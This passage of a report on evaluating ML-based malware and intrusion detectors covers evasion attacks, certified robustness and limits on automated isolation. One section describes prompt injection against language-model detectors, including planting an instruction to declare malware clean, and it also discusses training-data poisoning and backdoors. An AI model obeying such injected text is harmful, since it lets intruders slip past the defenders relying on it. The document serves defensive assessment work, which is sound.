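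By 2024 DARPA was handing the work over to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The tools would help an agency with the routine part of a test, such as checking whether a new version of the gateway model is easier to fool with known methods. They don't solve the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found, because a defence's developers could have prepared for any attack in a library. GARD also concentrated on images, video and sound, so an assessor of malware detectors would have to add the step that turns changed features back into a working file.

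### Three public cases from 2019 and 2020

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported a way to evade the machine-learning model in Cylance, a commercial antivirus product. They found that the model had learned a shortcut, giving too much weight to features of a particular video game. Adding text from the game to malware, without altering what the programs did, changed the model's classification of more than 80 per cent of a sample of 384 malicious files. Cylance released a fix but disputed the description "universal bypass", because the method defeated only one of the product's components.

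The second case involved Proofpoint Email Protection, an e-mail filter that wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, someone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model and use it to learn how to write malicious e-mails that would get better scores. Its inclusion in CVE, the standard public list of known flaws, shows that a model's behaviour can qualify as a security flaw even when the surrounding software works as designed.

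*CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. An agency that repaired flaws in order of severity might leave this one for months, yet a single e-mail that got through could start a serious intrusion. The remedy was to keep the filter's scores private, which is simpler than retraining the model and gives an attacker much less to copy.

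In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, went further and described evasion as a weakness of a whole class of algorithms. In its note VU#425163, it warned that an adversary who can interact with a model trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, can always fool it. CERT/CC acknowledged that the amount of interaction needed is often unclear. That amount is the most important number for a certificate, because a detector that takes a million queries to fool poses a much smaller risk than one that takes ten. The note does not cover detectors built from decision trees, but this does not mean they are safe.

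### Recent results, and whether the malware still worked

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest, a tree-based detector, without using its internal details. They trained a neural network to imitate the forest's labels, designed changes that fooled the network and applied them to the forest's inputs. An attacker with his own copy of a product could use this method, called a *transfer attack*. The data came from the EMBER collection of Windows programs, with each program reduced to 30 features.

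A crude one-step attack transferred better than a more careful ten-step one, with highest success rates of 52.9 and 45.2 per cent respectively. The researchers suggest that the longer attack was fitted too closely to quirks of the imitation network. They recommend the one-step method for large-scale testing with little computation. It would make a reasonable first check, but a detector that withstands it may still be fooled by a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a modest claim of robustness.

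The 52.9 per cent figure overstates the damage. By the formula in the paper, it includes files that the forest already got wrong before the attack, about 12 per cent of the total. It also includes harmless files that the attack made look malicious, which few intruders would want. The detection rate for malware alone, a clearer measure, fell from 89.3 to 47.5 per cent, so the attack hid roughly 47 per cent of the malware that the forest had been catching.

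None of these changes produced a file. Some of the 30 features are flags that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a program has a digital signature, but the attack could shift them by a fraction. This is the same error as setting *k* to 0.2 at the gateway. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and describe their results as an upper bound. That description is fair for these attacks, but Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who works on real files can sometimes do better.

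Chaudhary and Doppalpudi came closer to testing real files. Their attacks had to keep the structure of a Windows program valid, and 24.9 per cent of them both passed the format checks and evaded the defended classifier. A program with valid headers can still crash when someone opens it, and the paper doesn't mention running any of the programs.

An assessor could sort the evidence like this:

| Study | What the attack changed | Evidence that the result worked |
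|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Android apps | The apps installed and started; the design should preserve the malicious functions |
| Chaudhary and Doppalpudi | Features of Windows programs | Format checks only |
| Alevcan and colleagues | 30 features of each Windows program | None |

### Prompt injection into language-model detectors

Attackers can also deceive detectors built on language models through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in the data so that the model treats it as an instruction. An intruder at the gateway chooses his own domain names, file names and e-mail subjects. He could put an instruction to report the traffic as harmless in any of these, without changing the malicious program.

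*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* tested deceptive inputs on a detector that looks up similar past traffic before it decides. The researchers converted network records into text, stored 2,000 of them and used a small language model to classify 499 new ones. They then added an instruction to one of the stored records that the model consulted. When the model read that record alongside four clean ones, the attack changed the model's label 0.6 to 2.4 per cent of the time, depending on the instruction's wording. When the model read only the altered record, the attack succeeded 35 to 55 per cent of the time.

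Reading more records seems to weaken the effect of a false instruction. But the test let the attacker control only one of the five records, and someone who can write to the store once may be able to do so again. The defence moved suspicious records down the list, which can't help when the list has only one record. Even with five, it sometimes did harm. Under one attack, switching it on lowered the F1 score from 0.240 to 0.161 because the reordering pushed useful records out of place.

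The detector also performed poorly on unattacked records. Its F1 was 0.27, while a conventional tree-based model scored 0.68 on the same records. An attack can add fewer errors to a detector that already makes so many, so the low success rates may not carry over to a better one. The attack also changed stored text, not live traffic, so the experiment can't show whether an intruder could get an instruction into the store through a working connection.

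Each decision took about 1.9 seconds, which would limit where an agency could use such a detector. At 10 million events a day, the gateway would need more than 220 copies running at once, so the agency would probably reserve the language model for events that a faster detector had already flagged.

Attackers have begun to try prompt injection in malware. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported a sample containing text that told an AI model to ignore its instructions and declare the file clean. The text failed against the models Check Point tried, and the sample looked like an unfinished prototype. An assessor can test whether a detector is vulnerable by putting similar instructions in every field that an outsider controls. Repeating the test with harmless text of equal length would show whether the instructions or just the extra text had changed the verdict.

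### Adversarial training and what it costs

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developers attack their own model while it is learning. For each batch of examples, they search for altered versions that the current model gets wrong, give those versions the correct label and adjust the weights. They repeat this thousands of times. In mathematical terms, they choose the weights *w* to minimise the average of

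max *L*(*w*, *x*′, *y*), over all *x*′ in *A*(*x*),

where *L* measures the error, *y* is the correct label and *A*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker could make. Ordinary training minimises the average of *L*(*w*, *x*, *y*), without the search for the worst case.

Suppose the gateway's supplier trains the three-feature model on malware that waits random intervals. The new sum might be *z* = 2.5*a* + 1.0*r* − 2.5*k* − 1.6, which relies less on regularity. The malware that lowered *r* to 0.5 now raises an alert, because its score rises from 0.62 to just over 0.80. But the new model flags connections to a new domain when *r* is at least about 0.49, whereas the old one flagged them only when *r* was at least 0.80. Harmless software that contacts a new domain at moderately irregular times will now raise false alerts.

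The attacker who waits 31 days before using his domain also does slightly better than before, with a score of 0.33 instead of 0.43. He was outside *A*(*x*), so the training did nothing to stop him. More generally, a model trained against one kind of disguise may be no better at resisting others, and Tramèr and colleagues add that training against a weak attack produces a model that stronger attacks can defeat.

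Chaudhary and Doppalpudi measured the effect on a neural network trained on EMBER:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of attacks | 72.3% | 28.6% |
| Detection rate on unaltered malware | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| Overall accuracy on unaltered files | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Reported computing cost | 1× | 10× |

If these rates held at the gateway, the hardened detector would miss about one more of the 100 ordinary attacks each day. That would be worthwhile for an agency that expected many attackers to use disguises. But the comparison uses the model's default threshold, so it does not show how the detector would perform under the gateway's far stricter limit on false alerts.

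The tenfold slowdown is also hard to interpret. The search for altered versions slows training, and the paper cites a factor of 8 to 12. It also reports that the finished model handled only a tenth as many files per second. But adversarial training changes a network's weights and normally leaves its size alone, so the finished model should run about as fast as before. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi were comparing this method with their own defence, which they present as needing less computation, so an agency should measure the speed itself.

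Hardening can also reduce detection much more. In the Android experiments, before any attack, ordinary DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (90 per cent). The hardened version, which used a method other than adversarial training, caught 4,108 (69 per cent). Pierazzi and colleagues had configured it to lose no more than 2 per cent in AUC, so a small change in AUC accompanied a large drop in detection at the threshold in use. The two versions may also have had different false-positive rates, which would account for some of the gap.

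### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether a model must give up accuracy to become robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which it must. One feature agrees with the correct label with probability *p*, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are each weakly related to the label, but together they identify it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift every weak feature slightly, which is enough to make them all point to the wrong label. The paper proves that any model with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has accuracy under attack of at most *pδ*/(1 − *p*).

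If *p* is 0.95, a model that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, however much data or computing power goes into training it. A model that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate in both cases.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real data may not be like this. They measured several image collections and found that pictures of different things were further apart than the attacker's permitted changes could move them. A model that was both accurate and robust was therefore possible in principle, and they attributed the usual trade-off to current training methods.

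For the gateway model, the first view is closer to the truth. Malware and harmless software can produce the same three numbers, so no training method can separate them, but a different feature might. If the agency also recorded which program on the laptop opened the connection, malware using an unknown program would stand out from the normal file-sharing client, at least until the attacker learned to hide inside that client. An agency that finds the trade-off unacceptable should therefore consider better sensors before paying for more adversarial training.

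### Do real attackers bother?

In *“Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients”* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson, Pierazzi and colleagues made the best-known case for doubting that academic research reflects how attackers deceive detectors. In phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying, they found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos, rather than the carefully calculated changes that much of the research would have predicted. They urged researchers to study what attackers actually do and what it costs them. Practitioners seem to agree. Ennaji and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers' interviews with 28 organisations, which raised serious doubts about the relevance of academic work on these attacks.

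Later evidence mostly supports this account. The 2025 prompt-injection sample used a plain sentence and no calculation. Most of the more elaborate results since then come from laboratories, and several never produced working malware. Ennaji and colleagues report that transfer attacks often fail on network traffic because features vary so much between networks.

This is a good reason to expect simple attacks, but concluding that evasion is rare would be risky, since even blurring a logo is evasion. The records are also biased, because a disguise that works raises no alert and may never reach a researcher. One skilled person can also build a tool for many unskilled people. Pierazzi and colleagues warned of "adversarial malware as a service", in which customers would pay to have their malware altered automatically. The researchers' own tool needed only minutes for each app.

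The gateway's testers could spend the first two or three of their ten days on simple disguises, such as random delays, an older domain or a popular relay service. If these reduce the detection rate to below 70 per cent, the agency can stop the test and save money. If they don't, the testers should spend the remaining days studying this detector's defence and designing attacks against it.

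## What mathematical guarantees of robustness cover

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of, can alter a model's decision. The proof doesn't cover changes outside that limit. By contrast, if testers spend ten days trying to hide a piece of malware from a detector and fail, the agency learns only that those testers failed with the methods they tried.

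For the infected laptop, with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0, the model's sum is *z* = 3*r* − 1, which falls as the regularity feature *r* falls. If the attacker can lower *r* by at most 0.1, the worst case is a drop from 0.9 to 0.8. That gives a sum of 1.4 and a score of just over 0.80, so the alert stands. This one calculation covers every possible pattern of delays within the limit, but it doesn't cover the attacker in the earlier example, who lowered *r* by 0.4.

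Robustness is harder to prove for files because there are so many ways to change them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) estimate in *RS-Del* that checking every edit of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10^308 runs of the model. A proof therefore has to avoid checking every edit individually, and the three constructions below do this in different ways.

### Monotonic classifiers

Many attackers hide malware by adding harmless material to it, such as the video-game text that fooled Cylance. Suppose a file scanner adds 3 points for code that encrypts a user's documents and subtracts 4 if the file contains a trusted company's name. An attacker can then lower the score from 3 to −1 by pasting in the name. A *monotonic* classifier can add points for a feature but never subtract them, so its score would stay at 3.

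A classifier *f* is monotonic if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever every feature in *x*′ is at least as large as the same feature in *x*. For a model that takes a weighted sum, this means no weight can be negative.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotonic and the attacker's permitted changes can never lower a feature. A count of suspicious functions meets the second condition if the attacker can only add to the file, but the proportion of the file that looks encrypted does not, because harmless padding lowers it.

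The gateway's connection model meets neither requirement. Its weight for *k* is negative, and removing *k* would not be enough, because the attacker can lower *a* by waiting a month and *r* by adding delays. Monotonic classifiers suit the file scanner better.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the reverse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one working on some set of features. The robust detector's own output can serve as the feature, with 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, because the permitted changes can never lower it from 1 to 0. The result means that looking only at monotonic detectors doesn't rule out a better kind of robust detector, though it doesn't help anyone find good features.

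They chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of imported functions, and compared them with the much larger EMBER set. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected:

| Model and features | AUC | Files that no attack could hide | Does the proof apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, 40 chosen features | 0.923 | 99% | No |
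| Monotonic version, 40 chosen features | 0.762 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotonic version, EMBER features | 0.927 | 73.5% | No |
| Random forest, EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 0.952 | 100% | No |

The last model withstood every attack and was far more accurate than the model with a proof. But a test on 200 files without a failure is still compatible with a true failure rate of 1.5 per cent against the same attacks, and a new attack might succeed much more often. The third row shows that a supplier can build a monotonic classifier and get no guarantee from it, because the attacks could lower some EMBER features.

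The proof in the second row depends on the attacker not having the malware's source code. Gimenez and colleagues chose features that are difficult to change without the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. A foreign intelligence service that writes its own tools does have it, and could remove an imported function and rewrite the program to work without that function. An agency that expects such attackers should not count the proof as a guarantee against them.

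Gimenez and colleagues' other method, ERDALT, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. For example, if attackers replace one file-opening function with a near-identical one, the model can learn to count both together, so the swap has no effect. A neural network built this way had an AUC of 0.930, and the attacks failed on 96 per cent of the files. ERDALT's proof holds only if the developers know, when they train the model, every change the attacker can make, so Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust rather than certified.

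#### What monotonicity costs

A monotonic model can't lower a file's score because of evidence that the file is harmless. If a harmless backup program has every suspicious feature of a piece of ransomware, plus a valid signature and a help menu, the model must score it at least as high as the ransomware, so it can't flag the ransomware without also flagging the backup program.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed monotonic classification for malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro report in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that the 2018 classifier's detection rate fell by about 13 per cent. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the rate as 62 per cent on a collection of more than 1.1 million programs.

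Herzog and colleagues measured the cost for several designs on about 225,000 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results from July 2022 to December 2024. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew the model and added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps:

| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Detected malware hidden, ordinary | Detected malware hidden, monotonic |
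|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.305 | 0.236 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets, their own design | 0.481 | 0.384 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets loses the smallest share of its F1, about 20 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the linear model and 65 per cent for the neural network. It also has the highest monotonic score, largely because of how it combines evidence. An ordinary network adds up the contributions of all features, so fifty harmless ones worth −0.1 each can cancel a malicious one worth 3. MalSets keeps only the largest value on each of 200 internal scales, which added material can't lower, and its final step gives none of those scales a negative weight. MalSets also reads features that first appeared after training, which the other designs ignore. Herzog and colleagues estimate that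 32 per cent of the malware had the backup program's problem when the model used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3 per cent when it could read them all.

An incomplete constraint can be worse than none. Constraining only the last layer of the ordinary neural network lowered its F1 from 0.375 to 0.175, and the strongest attack still evaded it completely. An assessor should therefore check that the constraint covers every step from feature to score, and not rely on a product description that says "monotonic".

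Even MalSets has a low F1 in this test, but the test is hard because it spans years of drift and uses a broad definition of malware. The zeros in the last column apply only to malware that the detector had already caught.

#### Microsoft's use of monotonic models

Microsoft put its first monotonic models into Defender's cloud protection service in late 2018, after reading Incer and colleagues' work. Microsoft says they detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it runs both. Monotonic models are useful against malware such as LockerGoga, ransomware that its makers signed with trusted certificates, because they ignore the signature, which an ordinary model may treat as a sign of safety.

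In the same account, from around 2019, Microsoft reported that one of its three monotonic models was blocking malware that nothing else caught, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that the method can work at scale. Its drawbacks are harder to judge, because Microsoft gave no false-positive rate for the model and the service may have changed a great deal since.

Microsoft feeds the results of its classifiers into another model that makes the decision. This arrangement loses the guarantee if a low score from an ordinary model can outweigh a high score from a monotonic one, because an attacker can then still hide malware by adding harmless content. The agency could keep the guarantee by raising an alert whenever the monotonic model does, but it would then have to accept all of that model's false alarms.

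#### Attacks left open

An attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing or disguising the features that reveal the malware. Herzog and colleagues did not test this, though they acknowledge that it is feasible. They also warn that an attacker could poison the training data by adding malicious features to harmless samples, so that the model may learn to give those features little weight.

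### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* can be added to almost any model. The detector makes thousands of randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict. A small change by the attacker only slightly changes the collection of random copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes and can't overturn a large enough majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the limit for inputs made of continuous numbers, such as the brightness of pixels:

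*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

- *R* is the radius, the largest total change that the guarantee covers. It is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each number, so a larger *σ* means noisier copies.
- *p_A* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p_B* the probability that it gets the runner-up. Since nobody can test every possible copy, the calculation uses a cautiously low estimate of *p_A* and a cautiously high one of *p_B*.
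- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

If *σ* is 0.25 and the copies vote 90 per cent to 10, the radius is about 0.32. The attacker could change one pixel by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a hundred pixels by 0.032 each, without changing the answer. A vote of 99 per cent to 1 would raise the radius to 0.58. More noise also raises it, but only while the model can still recognise the copies.

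This measure doesn't work for a program file. Adding 0.3 to a byte is meaningless, and inserting a single byte at the start shifts every later byte by one position, which counts as an enormous change.

#### A guarantee in bytes

Huang and colleagues replaced the noise with random deletion. Their method makes copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability *p*, classifies the shortened copies and takes the majority result. They measure an attack by its *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original file into the altered one.

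Suppose a share *μ* of the copies of a malicious file vote "malicious", and an attacker then replaces *r* bytes. A random copy loses all *r* of those bytes with probability *p*^*r*. Such a copy could equally have come from the original file, so the attack can't affect its vote. In the worst case, all the copies that already voted "benign", a share of 1 − *μ*, are in this group, and every copy outside it changes sides. The share voting "malicious" is then still at least *p*^*r* − (1 − *μ*). The verdict holds as long as this is at least one half, which gives

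*r* ≤ log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers insertions and deletions. If *p* is 0.995, the limit is 138 bytes for a unanimous vote, 101 for a 90 per cent vote and 21 for a 60 per cent vote.

The detector estimates *μ* from a sample of copies (4,000 in the experiments), so each guarantee has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. More copies would allow a stricter limit on that chance.

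At this setting, each copy keeps only one byte in 200, yet the model can still classify files. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a thousand copies together include nearly the whole file, and because some signs of malware, such as how often each byte value occurs, survive heavy deletion.

#### Certified accuracy

*Certified accuracy* at a given distance is the share of test files that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee extending at least that far. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91 per cent at 128 bytes on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy was 96.5 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for the same type of model without smoothing.

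These results may overstate how well the method works. The harmless programs all came from one Windows 7 installation with about 300 extra packages, while the malware came from a public repository, so the model could have learned to recognise where a file came from. On another collection, drawn from files submitted to VirusTotal, smoothing with 99 per cent deletion cut accuracy from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent, and the typical guarantee was 68 bytes. The researchers also allowed one false alarm per 200 harmless files. The limit in the gateway claim is one per 100,000 connections, and a similar limit for files could reduce detection considerably.

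Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so the guarantee can favour malicious verdicts. Huang and colleagues required fewer votes for "malicious" and adjusted the underlying model to keep false alarms at the same level. This raised the median limit for malware from 137 bytes to 578 and lowered the limit for harmless files to 10. The model still missed about 7 per cent of the malware.

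#### How large are real disguises?

Huang and colleagues ran published attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and measured how much each one changed. The smoothed model in this test deleted 97 per cent of each file, which limits its guarantee to 22 bytes:

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Success against the ordinary model | Success against the smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|
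| Unimportant header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| The location of pieces of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Sections added from harmless programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

A guarantee against changes of up to 128 bytes would cover the typical header attack, but those attacks hardly ever worked. The attacks that did work changed more than a hundred times as many bytes. Smoothing weakened some of these attacks but made the model more vulnerable to another. The results also differed on the VirusTotal files, where adding harmless sections succeeded every time.

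Smoothed models look better when compared with signatures. When Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of hand-written rules on a sample of files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83 per cent of the matches. An attacker who changed those bytes could probably escape the rule, but he could not escape a smoothed model that way if it had a 128-byte guarantee for that file.

### Partition voting against poisoning

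The guarantees from monotonic models and smoothing cover changes to the file being examined. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee against changes to the training data. The supplier divides the training samples into separate groups, trains one model on each group and classifies each file by a vote of the models.

Suppose 250 models vote 170 to 80 that a file is malicious. Each training sample belongs to one group and affects only one model, so an attacker who inserts or removes a sample can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches from "malicious" to "benign" reduces the margin of 90 by two. After 44 insertions or removals, the vote is at worst 126 to 124, and the verdict is the same. After 45, the vote could be tied at 125 to 125.

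The guarantee therefore depends on how the vote breaks ties. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version in which a tie goes to the label with the lower number. If the supplier has numbered benign 0 and malicious 1, the attacker wins the tie and the guarantee covers only 44 insertions or removals. Altering a sample or its label counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same vote protects against 22 altered samples.

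The supplier has to keep the groups separate. A hash of each sample and its label decides which group it joins, so adding one file doesn't move any others. Training also has to be repeatable, because the proof assumes that the same data always produce the same model. Any step the groups share can break the guarantee. For example, if the supplier uses all the data to set one alert threshold for all 250 models, a few mislabelled files could change every vote at once. In the poisoning experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, most of the damage appeared in the threshold.

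*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, because a planted trigger also depends on poisoned samples. The guarantee doesn't cover disguised inputs that would have fooled the models without any poisoning.

How many poisoned samples the method can withstand depends on the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 inserted samples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both collections have tens of thousands of training images, but digits are so simple that a model can learn them from a small group of images.

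Malware is unlikely to be that simple. The backdoor experiments on EMBER altered 6,000 of 600,000 training files. Even if every model agreed, a guarantee against 6,000 insertions would need more than 12,000 models, and each would have fewer than 50 files to learn from. Protection against 250 insertions looks more realistic, since it needs just over 500 models with about 1,200 files each. It would still cover only files on which nearly all the models agree.

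*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each sample in several models in a controlled way. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is correct, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible result when they use the learning method that needs the least data. Large further gains would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

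### Failures that a proof does not prevent

An attacker can make more changes than the guarantee covers. Many malware authors compress or encrypt their programs and add a small piece of code that unpacks them when they run. This changes nearly every byte, so it exceeds a limit of 128 bytes, and it can hide the features that a monotonic model would have counted. A new technique also falls outside the guarantee unless it uses only the permitted changes.

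Robust answers can also be wrong. If the antivirus engines labelled a family of malware as harmless, all 250 models might classify its next member as benign. The supplier could then remove 100 of the mislabelled samples and be guaranteed the same wrong answer. A detector that relies on a shortcut, such as traces of a trusted company's software, can be just as robust. If thousands of shortened copies of a file all contain enough of those traces, the detector will give them the same label whether or not the file is safe.

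A guarantee can fail because of errors outside the model, even when its proof is correct. Suppose the file scanner is monotonic but reads only the first 2 megabytes of each file, as the model in Huang and colleagues' experiments did. An attacker who can put 2 megabytes of harmless material ahead of the malicious code stops the scanner from reading that code, and the score falls even though he has only added content. The proof relied on additions never removing a feature, which is false when the scanner reads only part of the file. Similarly, no guarantee about the model would have helped with the ZIP archive that the gateway and the laptop read differently.

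### Running cost and retraining

Monotonic models take about as much computation to run as ordinary models of the same design. Partition voting runs every model on every event, so 250 models examining 10 million events a day would make 2.5 billion classifications daily. Training adds less computation because each model learns from only a small share of the data.

Smoothing takes the most computing time. Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours, or roughly 17 seconds a file, to classify about 13,900 test files and calculate their guarantees. The ordinary model classified the same files in five minutes. If 1 per cent of the gateway's daily events were files, the agency would need about 20 such machines running all day. Most of the time seems to go on making the shortened copies, a step the researchers had not optimised, so a commercial version could be much faster.

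The agency could save money by calculating guarantees only for a set of test files. It would then have a certified accuracy figure for the detector but would not know whether a guarantee covered a particular file that arrived later.

Retraining affects the three methods differently. A retrained model is still monotonic if the supplier applies the same constraint each time. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, no attack hid malware from a monotonic detector over 30 months of monthly updates, even when the disguised malware went back into the training data. Updates can still change which malware the detector catches, so the agency has to repeat the accuracy tests.

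With smoothing, each guarantee depends on the model's votes, so a new model requires the supplier to recalculate every guarantee and any overall figure, such as 91 per cent at 128 bytes.

Partition voting needs a running total of poisoned samples, because the limit of 44 applies to all of them in the training data, not just those added since the last update. An attacker who inserts ten a week will exceed the limit in the fifth week, even if the vote on the file is still 170 to 80.

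## Deciding what the detector may do, and when to withdraw permission

An official who knows that a detector catches 90 per cent of malware still has to decide what it may do when it finds some. Evidence that justifies an alert may be far too weak to justify cutting a machine off from the network, so the agency should decide on each action separately.

### Four levels of permission

| What the detector may do | Evidence the agency needs | Harm of a false alarm |
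|---|---|---|
| Rank events for analysts | Analysts find more planted attacks in a day with the ranking than without it | A harmless event goes near the top of the list, and a real attack further down may go unread |
| Raise alerts | The tests in the gateway claim, including ten days of attempted evasion | About ten minutes of an analyst's time |
| Propose isolating a machine, subject to a person's approval | The same tests, plus an exercise that measures how often analysts approve false proposals | Ten minutes if the analyst refuses, and a disconnected user if not |
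| Isolate a machine automatically | A trial of at least three weeks in which the detector only records what it would have isolated, and a test by people who try to provoke false isolations | Lost work on a laptop, missed payments on a server, or physical damage at a pumping station |

At the limits set in the gateway claim, the detector raises about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. If it isolated a different machine after each false alert, an agency with 5,000 office computers would needlessly disconnect 2 per cent of them every day.

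A higher threshold for isolation would reduce this. Suppose the agency could accept one false isolation a week. A five-day week amounts to 25,000 machine-days of use, so the limit is one false isolation per 25,000 machine-days. By the rule of three, the agency would need three weeks, or 75,000 machine-days, without a false isolation to support that limit. Even that might not be enough, because machine-days are not independent. For example, a new accounting program could set off the detector on 40 computers in one morning.

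The agency also has to compare the harm of a false isolation with the benefit of acting quickly. Let *q* be the share of isolations that are correct, *B* the damage avoided by not waiting for a person, and *C* the harm done by isolating a healthy machine. Automatic isolation is worthwhile if *qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, if *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* is $1,000 and *C* is $200 for a laptop, *q* has to exceed only 17 per cent. The gateway detector's *q* is already about 47 per cent at its alert threshold. For a server that pays pensions, *B* might be $20,000 and *C* $500,000, so *q* would have to exceed 96 per cent. The same detector could therefore have different permissions on different machines. But these costs are guesses, and the formula treats *q* as fixed, although an attacker may be able to lower it.

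### False alarms that an attacker provokes

Suppose an attacker persuades 300 employees to leave a web page open. For each visitor, the page loads a tiny image every ten minutes from a different domain, which the attacker registered last week. Each domain is new, the connections are perfectly regular and nobody else in the agency uses that domain, so the score is 0.88, well above the threshold. None of the computers has malware, but a detector with permission to isolate them would cut off all 300, letting the attacker shut down a department for the price of 300 domain names.

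Automatic action can do similar damage by accident. After an update in April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified a core Windows file as a virus and quarantined it. Windows XP computers in many organisations lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The fault was in a signature, but a learned model with permission to quarantine files could cause the same kind of damage.

Several limits would help at the gateway. The agency could require evidence from the computer itself, such as an unknown program opening the connection, which would rule out the browser in this example. It could also exclude important servers and limit automatic isolations to five an hour. After the fifth, the detector should ask for approval instead of ignoring further alerts. Otherwise, the attacker could use up the limit with five decoys and then begin the real intrusion.

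Isolation could also end after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it. This limits the harm of a mistaken isolation but reconnects an infected laptop if no analyst reviews the case in time, so it suits only an agency with analysts on duty all night.

### Requiring evidence before a disruptive action

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that has to gather evidence before it can disrupt anything. One threat they consider is an attacker who alters logs so that ordinary activity looks malicious and an automated defence overreacts. Their system works like this:

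1. Software examines past logs to estimate which kinds of event cause others. For example, a program has to start before it can send data.
2. The system uses these relationships to build a map of permitted steps, from an alert through evidence gathering to containment. It can't jump straight from an alert to containment.
3. Two models each propose a permitted step. One learns mainly to stop attacks, and the other learns to oppose disruption that the evidence doesn't support.
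4. The system calculates a score from how far the models agree, how clear the explanation is and how well past cases cover the situation. A high score lets it act, a middling one makes it collect more evidence, and a low one sends the case to a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from internet-connected devices. It detected 96.1 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent, while three other detectors had false-positive rates between 8.4 and 11.2 per cent. Removing the causal map raised the system's false-positive rate to 59.4 per cent, and removing the cautious model raised it to 21.2 per cent. Both parts therefore seem to reduce false positives, at least in this system.

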